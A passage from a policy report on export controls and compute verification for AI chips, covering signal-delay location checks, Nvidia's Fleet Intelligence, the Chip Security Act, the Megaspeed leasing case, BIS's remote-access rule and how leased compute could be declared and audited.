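An owner who wanted to fake a chip's location would probably try to extract its private key. A smuggler could then put the key in a cheap computer in Malaysia and send the chip to China. The computer would answer challenges quickly and with a valid signature. Forwarding each challenge to the real chip would not work, because the detour would delay the answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats key extraction as the main security issue. Each chip has its own key, so smugglers would have to extract the keys one by one, unless a design flaw let them extract many at once.

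One proposed remedy is to also identify the chip by its physical quirks. No two chips are exactly alike, and Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, used these differences to re-identify GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* uses a map of the tiny delays inside each chip, a method that also works on rented chips that offer no attestation. A stronger option is to enclose the accelerator and a separate security processor in a case that destroys the chip if somebody opens it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* estimates that this would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

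### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already runs a large monitoring system, now called Fleet Intelligence. It announced the tool in December 2025 as an optional service for data-centre operators to track temperature, power use and faults. Customers would install it themselves, and Nvidia stressed that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. Nvidia says the agent collects signed measurements from the GPUs and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service. The service compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on request. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses data from the servers and communication delays to judge location. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country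 a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling (relayed in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026).

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a previously optional tool, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The requirement does not cover American cloud companies or businesses that run their own GPUs. The announcement came days before Jensen Huang's Senate testimony and shortly after the new US rule on remote access to chips. A sales executive at an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia said his company would gladly promise to install the tool if this helped its customers get approved for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

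Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers "over 100,000" data-centre GPUs, a small share of what the company has sold. Its spokesperson mentioned "millions of controlled GPUs" in 2025, and even if that meant only two million, the tool would cover about 5 per cent of them. The tool's coverage is also small compared with the number of chips smuggled. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025.

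Many of the chips that worry Washington would be hard to bring into the system. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, and chips cannot respond to a remote challenge while they are in storage. The H200 also belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which Fleet Intelligence can monitor but not attest, because the tool supports attestation only from the next generation, Blackwell, onward.

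### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia can change its own requirement at any time, but the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would legally require some form of location check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and its supporters have since tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip measures for that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). None of these measures had yet become law.

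The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, make it possible to verify reliably whether somebody has diverted the chip. It need not use signal delay. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as site inspections, company statements and location signals. Rehman objects that the text asks for "periodic" rather than unannounced audits, which is a fair complaint given what allegedly happened in the warehouses of Super Micro's customer.

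The duty would apply to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. The act would not cover an American firm's data centre in Texas, and neither does Nvidia's new requirement. A domestic regulator would need a separate law, or the firm's agreement, to use the same technology.

### The case for cheap, continuous checks

Supporters mostly argue that remote checks would cost little. Avellar estimates under $1 million for the firmware work and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. The upper figure is about 4 per cent of what BIS's enforcement unit requested for 2027. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is less optimistic, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial". But its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per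 dollar than signal-delay checks did.

That result depends on the model's assumptions, and CSET still wants inspectors to follow up leads from the remote checks. This division of labour seems right, because BIS has few officials abroad and they would waste less time if they knew which chips had stopped responding.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's own trade association, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the same proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", as Newsroom America reported. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Still, Nvidia's later decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on neoclouds makes it hard to argue that no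 such technology can work.

### Security holes and foreign customers

The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that the act would give hackers more places to break in, and that passing it through the defence bill leaves too little room for debate. Every monitored server has to run extra software and contact an outside service. An attacker who took over that service could learn where many of the world's largest clusters are, and one who corrupted a firmware update could do much more damage.

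The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that the bill has little in common with the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. Companies would receive the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This addresses the worry about surveillance better than the worry about hackers, who could still try to break in whichever company holds the data. Designers can limit the damage by making the agent read-only, as Nvidia says its agent is, and by publishing the code, as Nvidia does.

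Technical distinctions may not reassure foreign customers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that signal-delay checks need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, but that for Nvidia both worries amount to a loss of trust overseas, which could reduce its sales. China's government has also opposed such tracking. Nobody has good evidence on how many buyers would switch to another supplier. The new requirement for neoclouds should provide some, since those companies can now compare being monitored by Nvidia with buying elsewhere.

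### Who controls the evidence

With Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia makes the chip, certifies its key, publishes the reference values and runs the service that decides whether the chip passes. It also sells to the companies it is checking. A regulator that accepts Nvidia's results is in a similar position to one that accepted Super Micro's audit of its own customer, although daily signed data would give an outsider much more to re-examine.

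CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even when its owner changes. Customers can already send some evidence to a company other than Nvidia. Intel lists attestation of Nvidia's H100 and B200 among the functions of its verification service. Any verifier must still rely on Nvidia for the certificates, because only Nvidia knows which keys it put into which chips.

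A regulator could therefore let Nvidia issue the certificates but send its own challenges and keep the signed answers. If it published its checking software, Nvidia could not quietly pass a favoured customer. Nvidia could still, in principle, certify a key that belongs to no real chip. Occasional physical tests would guard against this, as would comparing the number of certificates with the number of chips that came out of the packaging plants.

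### Chips that cannot answer

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking does not fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. The criticism is strongest for chips in transit or waiting in a warehouse. As Avellar acknowledges, remote checks cannot detect a diversion that happens before somebody installs and connects the chip. In the Super Micro case, the logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers at this stage. The checks would still have exposed that scheme eventually, because someone would have had to explain why 2,107 servers never came online.

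Remote checks also can't reach some working chips, because operators of sensitive systems sometimes keep them air-gapped, or cut off from outside networks. The act allows on-site audits of such sites, as the Center for AI Safety points out, but those audits bring back the staffing problem that remote checks were meant to solve. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a partial alternative in which nearby systems keep confirming one another's presence. The owner would have to move the whole group to avoid raising an alarm. However, an outsider would know only that the machines were together, not where they were.

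Avellar suggests asking owners to post randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A chip in another country would be hard to deliver in time. Operators already cope with the disruption of pulling chips out of working servers. One American supercomputing centre with 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year because of failures. Avellar rates this method as highly effective, but CSET's researchers think posted chips and video inspections both fall short on security. CSET's caution seems justified unless embassy staff can power up the chips they receive. A smuggler who can put a false serial number on a server can put one on a chip, and an owner could keep a few genuine chips nearby and relabel one to match whichever chip the embassy requested.

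Older chips are a shrinking problem for estimates of total computing power, because firms replace them and each new generation is much faster, but they still matter for now. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that chips without secure enough features may need replacing before a verifier can rely on them, and that on-chip verification has severe security problems. The paper is about agreements between rival governments, where a state might spend heavily to break into the hardware. An American firm that risks fines and prosecution is a weaker opponent, so a domestic regulator can probably accept chips that a treaty inspector could not.

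### What remote checks add to a compute declaration

Take the firm that declared 10,000 chips at four sites, but was missing 600 from site C and kept another 2,500 at an undeclared site E. If every declared chip were enrolled, the regulator would receive 9,400 signed responses a day and a list of the 600 chips that did not respond. Chips sometimes stop responding because they break down or technicians take servers offline, so the regulator could ask the firm to explain any chip that had not responded for two weeks. A chip under repair would soon respond again, but one the firm had sold would not.

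Daily checks also make it difficult for a firm to present the same chips at several sites. If 3,000 chips are supposed to be at site B and 1,400 at site C, the regulator should receive 4,400 different signatures, and the firm cannot reach that number by moving servers between sites before a visit. Signal delay would not reveal a permanent move from site C to another building in the same city, so the regulator still has to confirm occasionally which building the chips are in.

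Remote checks would not detect the 2,500 chips at site E. Nobody would have enrolled them, so the regulator would not have their serial numbers or know to expect a response from them. The regulator could narrow this gap by requiring sellers to enrol chips before delivery, which would let it notice any accelerator that never came online. This would amount to a registry with daily checks, and it would miss chips already in use and chips that a firm had designed for itself.

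The only technical way to make concealment impossible would be to build chips that stop working unless they check in. Foreign customers fear such a kill switch, and the bill's supporters say the bill does not require one. Even *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft scheme for verifying AI agreements between rival states, acknowledges that its design fails if somebody can build data centres that the verifier does not know about. It treats this problem as out of scope and expects the solution to be more political than technical.

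## Leased compute and the question of who holds it

Much of the AI industry rents its chips. A rented accelerator can belong to one company, sit in a second company's building and run jobs for a third, and the chip's signed response doesn't show who any of them are. A regulator that adds up declarations without accounting for these relationships can get a badly wrong total even if every declaration is true. Export officials face a similar problem, because for years Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad without the licence they needed to buy them.

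### One cluster, five companies

In a hypothetical cluster of 8,000 H100s, a finance company owns the chips and leases them to a neocloud, which operates them. A data-centre landlord owns the building and supplies electricity and cooling, but cannot log in to the machines. The neocloud keeps 500 chips as spares and rents the other 7,500 to an AI firm, the tenant. The AI firm uses 5,500 of these and sublets the other 2,000 to a small laboratory, the sub-tenant.

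Suppose a regulator asks every company how many accelerators it "has". Each could defend a large number or zero:

| Company | Chips it could declare | Its argument for declaring none |
|---|---|---|
| Finance company (owner) | 8,000 | It has never operated a computer |
| Landlord | 8,000 | It owns only the building |
| Neocloud (operator) | 8,000 | It leases the chips from one company and rents them to others |
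| AI firm (tenant) | 7,500 | It bought a service, not hardware |
| Laboratory (sub-tenant) | 2,000 | It has no contract with the neocloud |
| Total | 33,500 | 0 |

The regulator's total will be more than four times the number of chips in the building if all five give the larger number, and it will omit the cluster entirely if all five give zero.

Cloud companies also rent the same chips to different customers at different times. If one customer uses 1,000 chips from midnight to noon and another uses them from noon to midnight, both can truthfully declare 1,000 chips. Counting chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour) avoids this double counting. Each customer used 12,000 chip-hours that day, and the total of 24,000 is what 1,000 chips can supply in a day.

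### Counting each chip once

Four rules would prevent most of these errors:

1. The company that can switch the machines on and off on the reporting date declares them, by serial number. For chips in storage, this is whoever controls the store. Only these entries count towards the total stock.
2. Owners and landlords file a supporting entry that names the operator. The regulator compares these entries with the operator's and never adds them.
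3. Every company in the chain from the operator down declares how much computing power it controlled or received and how much it passed on, and names the companies on either side. The difference is its own use.
4. If a company does not name the next user, the regulator treats that company as the user.

Applied to the same cluster, the rules for use give:

| Company | Controlled or received | Passed on | Own use |
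|---|---|---|---|
| Neocloud | 8,000 | 7,500 | 500 |
| AI firm | 7,500 | 2,000 | 5,500 |
| Laboratory | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Total | | | 8,000 |

The last column now matches the number of chips in the building. For rentals that start and stop during the quarter, the same table can list chip-hours instead of chips.

The rules also make omissions easier to find. If the AI firm doesn't report its rental, the neocloud's entry still lists it as the recipient of 7,500 chips. If the AI firm hides only the sub-lease, it gains nothing, because the regulator attributes the laboratory's 2,000 chips to it. To hide their use completely, the AI firm and the laboratory would have to agree on a false story with the neocloud, and the owner's and landlord's entries would still show 8,000 chips in use.

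Leasing chains that cross a border are harder to verify. An American tenant of a Malaysian neocloud would have to declare its rental, but the neocloud might not have to report to the American regulator, which would then have no matching record to check. Sister companies can also each rent too little compute to attract attention, so the regulator has to add up the use of all companies with the same ultimate parent. That requires reliable ownership records.

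### Megaspeed's purchases and the inspection of June 2025

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025, is the best-documented example of a long leasing chain. Nobody required Megaspeed to report its position in the chain, so investigators and journalists have had to reconstruct it from other records.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has acquired between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 GPUs. That comes to about $34,500 per GPU, a plausible price for chips that come with servers, so the two figures are at least consistent. An investigator can use them to estimate how many chips to look for, but not to establish where Megaspeed installed the chips or who ran jobs on them.

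Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities had sought records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025, BIS asked Nvidia for a much broader set of sales records. Senator Mike Rounds said at the December hearing that this request covered indirect as well as direct sales, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). For the indirect sales, Nvidia could hand over only what its server makers had told it.

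Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. Jensen Huang told the senators that Nvidia teams had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence to support the claims of diversion. Some equipment was still in boxes, waiting to be installed. Teter halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look inside some of the boxes.

The visits could not establish that all the equipment was there if the team had not seen all of it, and boxed servers are the easiest to fake. Megaspeed may have refused to open boxes because it was worried about damage or a customer's confidentiality, so the refusal does not prove that they were empty. Prosecutors have since alleged that the Super Micro scheme, in which brokers showed auditors replica servers, partly served Megaspeed.

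Rounds also asked when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department that it was cutting off a customer, and Huang said he did not know. A supplier's decision to stop selling to a customer is valuable evidence for a regulator, which could require suppliers to report such decisions within days.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Import records are good evidence that goods entered a country under a company's name. They are less useful for showing who holds or uses a machine later, because it can change hands or customers without passing through customs again.

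The Commerce Department then paused its inquiry into Megaspeed at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). There were no known charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed as of 11 November. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

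### The contracts with Alibaba's subsidiary

The most detailed evidence comes from Megaspeed's records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which Reuters reviewed. The records list US$13.3 billion of contracts for Nvidia hardware that is subject to US export controls on China. AsiaOne carries the Reuters report as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), with the headline figure in Singapore dollars.

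That is nearly three times what Megaspeed reportedly spent on such hardware, but the gap could exist even if no chips are missing. An approved contract may never lead to a delivery. The records also mix equipment orders with customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans, so the same rack of servers could be counted when Megaspeed orders it and again when a customer pays to use it. Adding up contracts in a leasing chain can inflate a dollar total, just as adding up declarations inflates a count of chips.

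Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One is a $2.12 billion refundable deposit for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both amended an existing agreement under which Megaspeed supplied computing power from overseas data centres, so Apex was paying to use the machines rather than to take delivery of them.

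Both entries come to about $3.45 million per system. An eight-GPU server costs far less, so each system was probably a rack of 72 GPUs. That would put about 44,000 GPUs in the first entry and 32,000 in the second. Adding the two totals could count some GPUs twice, because the deposit and the order may cover some of the same racks. The matching prices also suggest that Apex's deposit covered roughly the full cost of the hardware, although Megaspeed was to own and operate it.

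Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledged specified computer and network equipment to Apex in an agreement dated 18 June 2024, according to Malaysian company records cited in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). Apex would have a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The arrangement was still active on 11 November 2026.

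A customer that pays for the machines in advance and holds security over its supplier's equipment starts to look like the buyer. But the arrangement may be innocent, since any customer that had paid a young company billions of dollars for a future service would want security. The pledge also dates from before Nvidia was shipping Blackwell systems in large numbers, so it may concern other machines. The pledge is evidence of a financial relationship, but it doesn't show whether Apex or anyone else at Alibaba ever logged in.

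The US short-seller Culper Research had alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases by routing billions of dollars through Apex. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, which is a reason to want other evidence. The company records and the Reuters documents support its claim that money and security passed between the companies, but they don't establish what the arrangement was for.

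Reuters notes that its documents do not identify the end users of the computing power, show whether Chinese firms accessed it remotely, or show hardware reaching China. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited other reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had turned up in Shanghai. Huang replied in his written testimony, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China".

### The blacklisting and the promised census

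By 12 November 2026, Megaspeed had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Eleven days later, Washington blacklisted both Megaspeed and Apex over concerns about possible diversion to unauthorised users. The blacklisting will make it harder for them to obtain more American technology, but it does not establish where any of the chips are.

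The census could be more informative if the lawyers have somebody test the machines and compare them with suppliers' delivery records. Without those records, they cannot tell whether the result should have been 136,000 or 100,000. Because Megaspeed is paying for the work, outsiders will want to see the method and the list as well as the total.

Even a perfect census of GPUs would provide little information about who uses them. It could locate every GPU in Malaysia without showing whether Chinese companies had used them.

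All the companies reject the allegations against them. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, and that it cooperated with US inspections. Alibaba disputes Apex's blacklisting and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Nvidia says its policy is to follow the export rules and that it is cooperating with Congress.

### Why renting was treated differently from buying

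Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a US licence to receive advanced chips, even if it is in another country. BIS repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). A Singapore subsidiary such as Apex therefore needed a licence to buy restricted Nvidia chips.

Export controls treated renting chips differently from buying them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the difference to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reasoned that a customer who uses a computer remotely receives no hardware, software or controlled technology, and it reaffirmed its conclusion in 2014.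 This was reasonable when cloud computing mostly meant storage and websites, but it became a large gap once the controls were meant to restrict access to chips.

The gap was never entirely clear. The 2023 rules also aimed to curb shipments of chips that someone else acquired on a Chinese company's behalf. If a tenant pays the full price of the hardware up front, lawyers could dispute whether the operator bought the chips for itself.

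### The interim rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's remote-access rule narrows this gap. It requires a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre if the sender has "knowledge" that the centre will supply significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies from Macau or arms-embargoed countries such as China. The rule also applies if the customer's ultimate parent is in one of those places. BIS reviews applications case by case.

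A data centre crosses the threshold of 12 million TPP with its 759th H100, or in practice its 95th eight-chip server. The newer Blackwell GPUs each have a TPP of about 36,000 or more, so fewer than five racks of 72 are enough. If the 440 systems in the Apex order were such racks, they would total roughly 100 times the threshold.

The threshold is based on the combined speed of the rented chips, not on how long the customer keeps them. A Chinese company that rents 750 H100s for a year stays below it. At 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak speed, those chips would perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, just under the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A Chinese company that rents 8,000 H100s for one week gets about a fifth as much computing, but its supplier needs a licence.

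#### Linked data centres

An operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing a customer's chips between buildings, because the rule adds up chips across "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities with network connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s at each of two sites. Each site supplies 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold, but together they supply 15.8 million, which is above it. The operator needs a licence only if the sites are linked.

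The building is becoming a poor unit for counting chips. Limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators beyond single data centres (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*), and Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect sites in different regions. A domestic compute declaration would need a similar definition of a link, preferably one that an engineer could test by measuring the connection.

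Under this definition, a customer could avoid the limit by renting 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. It would then have 7,500 in total, none of which would require a licence on this ground. Slow connections between the ten groups of chips would make them awkward to use for a single large training run, but they would be adequate for running finished models or for many small experiments.

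#### Knowledge and changes of use

Under US export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if a chip seller deliberately avoids asking who a data centre's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether persons in the listed countries own them directly or indirectly.

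The duty continues after delivery. A Malaysian operator might buy 5,000 H100s to serve a local bank. If the bank leaves two years later and a Chinese-owned company rents 1,000 of the chips, the operator needs a licence because the use has changed, even though no hardware has moved. According to Morrison Foerster, the duty applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. This is a substantial change from traditional export control, in which officials mostly looked for goods that had been moved elsewhere.

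Operators already supplying significant computing power to such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The applications should produce the first official list of these arrangements, at least for operators that choose to apply.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS says these systems do not pose the same security threat. But the exemption is difficult to check, since the same accelerators can train a recommender system and a language model on the same day. An inspector who found 5,000 chips serving a Chinese retailer would need evidence of what jobs they had run to know whether the operator had broken the rule.

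#### The five countries and American buyers

The rule has a separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use the chips. This requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files the required reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security takes these reports through an "Exclusion Note" submission on its website and warns that the instructions may change.

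The exception applies only to the requirement for those five countries. If an American company opens a data centre in Malaysia and rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese-owned customer, the remote-access requirement still applies. It seems not to apply if the data centre is in Texas, because an American operator renting out chips already in the United States is not exporting them.

### Objections to the rule

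BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the industry's formal response is still incomplete. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies affected by the rule, says the key issues to raise include the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. It also suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is sensible legal advice, but if many operators follow it, officials will have more small, separate clusters to monitor, which is harder.

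The rule also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators who relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to object if officials now treat those deals as violations, though operators who bought chips with a Chinese customer's money have a weaker case.

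The word "indirectly" will probably cause the most practical trouble. A data centre operator may know its own customer, a reseller in Singapore, but have no contract with the reseller's customers. To comply, the operator has to make the reseller disclose its client list, which the reseller will regard as its most valuable secret. This is a burden, but without it a firm could avoid the rule by leasing through a single intermediary.

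Some critics object to how the government produced the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Unusual authorship matters if the officials who must enforce the definitions had little part in drafting them, though it does not in itself make a rule bad.

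Singapore's government defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" and said it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The government is discussing the details with US officials. Its cooperation matters because Singaporean authorities can demand records from Megaspeed and Apex that BIS cannot.

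Industry pressure has changed such rules before. In May 2025, amid protests from companies and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. The November rule formally rescinds it. In its comments on the Diffusion Rule, however, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) called export controls "an important tool for safeguarding national security".

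### Know-your-customer rules for cloud companies

Several proposals would require companies that rent out accelerators to run know-your-customer checks, as banks do. Cloud operators are well placed to run these checks because they have contracts with their customers and can cut off access within minutes, whereas a chip seller has little control after delivery.

The Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024 for American providers of "infrastructure as a service", which rent out raw computing power. The rule would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. It would also have required them to report foreign customers' training runs if the resulting model could be useful for malicious cyber activity.

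The rule appears never to have become final. The training reports depended on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The identity checks rested on a separate order from President Trump's first term, so the revocation alone did not prevent the department from finishing that part.

The proposal would have covered Chinese companies renting chips inside the United States, which the November 2026 rule seems to miss. It would have done little to verify an American AI firm's declaration, because its duties concerned foreign customers. A domestic regulator would have to extend these duties to American tenants above a certain size. It could also require providers to ask whether a tenant resells its capacity, since otherwise the identity check stops at the first intermediary.

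#### The terms for chips sold to China

US law already imposes know-your-customer duties for rented chips in one narrow area. In January 2026, BIS began considering licences case by case for exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China and Macau. The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), include several on remote access.

The exporter must obtain a description of the recipient's procedures for keeping out prohibited users, such as military and intelligence bodies, and pass it to BIS. It must also list the intended remote users that are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or have an ultimate parent in one of those countries. If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the recipient will not transfer the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. The recipient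 may not give prohibited users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

Under these terms, somebody must record the sub-tenants' names, which no one seems to have required of Megaspeed. But the names reach BIS third-hand, passing from the tenant to the data centre to the exporter. The list also describes the users intended at the time of the application, and a cloud company's customers change every week.

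The condition on model weights is even harder to enforce. A set of weights is a file that somebody can copy to a disk or send over the internet, and inspecting the chips would not reveal the copy. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but its visits to China still depend on the Chinese government.

### What a provider's logs can reveal

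A cloud company keeps records of its tenants for its own purposes. Its billing system logs which account reserved which machines and for how long. Its monitoring tools usually record power use, temperature and faults, and its network equipment records how much data moves between machines and out of the building. A regulator could learn a good deal from these records without seeing the tenant's data or model.

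For example, if an account reserved 2,000 H100s for 30 days, the log shows 1.44 million chip-hours. At the chips' 16-bit peak, that is 5.1 × 10^24 operations, the most the tenant could have done in that format. At a more realistic 40 per cent of peak, it is about 2.1 × 10^24. Power readings can narrow the estimate, because idle accelerators use much less electricity than busy ones.

The pattern of network traffic also gives some indication of what the chips are doing. Chips training a large model together constantly exchange data with each other and send little to the outside world, while chips serving a chatbot exchange messages with many users all day. This distinction is probably good enough for choosing which tenants to question, though it is rough and a tenant could add false traffic to disguise a training run.

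Providers that manage less of the system record less about how it is used. A cloud company that manages the software on its servers can record individual jobs. One that rents out whole machines for tenants to install their own software may record only the reservation, the power and the network traffic. A data-centre landlord has an electricity meter and a list of who entered the building. None of them can tell from these records whether a tenant has let somebody else use its password.

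#### A tenant with several clouds

No provider's log covers what a tenant does elsewhere. Suppose an AI firm trains a model for 60 days on 4,000 H100s rented from one cloud company, running them at 40 per cent of peak. It then moves the partly trained model to the same number of chips at a second company for another 60 days, and finishes with 60 days at a third. Each provider's log is consistent with about 8.2 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the full training run used about 2.5 × 10^25.

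Moving the model between clouds would hardly slow the firm down. A model with 200 billion parameters takes up about 3 terabytes when saved with everything needed to resume training. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer that in about 40 minutes.

If a firm leases compute from three providers, a regulator who wants to find the total has to collect reports from all three and recognise that they concern the same customer. This is easy if the firm signed every contract in its own name, but if it used a subsidiary for one and a reseller for another, the reports will contain three unrelated names. Providers would need to record a common identifier for each customer's ultimate parent company, and resellers would have to report the chip-hours they passed on.

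The regulator could reduce the burden by asking only for quarterly totals above a minimum, such as 100,000 chip-hours per customer, which is about 46 accelerators running continuously. It would then need the raw logs only if the totals disagreed with the tenant's declaration. Setting the minimum much higher would save little work for the largest providers and make it easier to split a big rental among small providers.

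These reports would still omit a firm's own data centres, which have no outside provider to report on them, and computing rented from any foreign cloud companies that refuse to take part. For foreign rentals, the American regulator could demand contracts and invoices from the tenant, which is within its jurisdiction, but it would first need some reason to suspect that the rental existed.

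## Company accounts and ownership records

A firm that rents chips without telling the regulator still has to pay for them, and the payments should appear in its accounts, which it prepares mainly for investors and lenders rather than for the regulator. But accounts record dollars, not chips, and they cover only the companies that the firm treats as part of its group. The regulator therefore has to estimate the number of chips from the amounts spent and work out for itself which companies belong together.

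### Where chips appear in the books

A firm that buys accelerators records them as property and equipment, at the price it paid plus delivery and installation. It then writes off part of that cost each year as depreciation. If it spreads the cost of $2.8 billion of chips evenly over five years, its balance sheet will show $1.68 billion after two years, even if every chip is still running. A regulator should therefore start from the original cost, which companies usually give in a note to the accounts.

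A firm that leases equipment for more than a year normally records an asset (its right to use the equipment) and a debt (the rent it owes) once the owner makes the equipment available. Until then, the lease appears only in a note to the accounts, if at all.

Under US accounting rules, a cloud contract counts as a lease if it covers specific equipment and the customer controls how that equipment is used. A firm that reserves 100 particular racks and decides what runs on them probably has a lease. If the cloud company can move the work to other machines whenever it likes, the firm is buying a service and records only the running cost. Two firms could therefore use the same number of chips, but only the one with a lease would show them on its balance sheet.

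| How the firm gets its chips | Where they usually appear |
|---|---|
| Buys and installs them | Property and equipment |
| Buys them but has not installed them | Construction in progress, along with half-built data halls |
| Pays before delivery | Prepayments or deposits |
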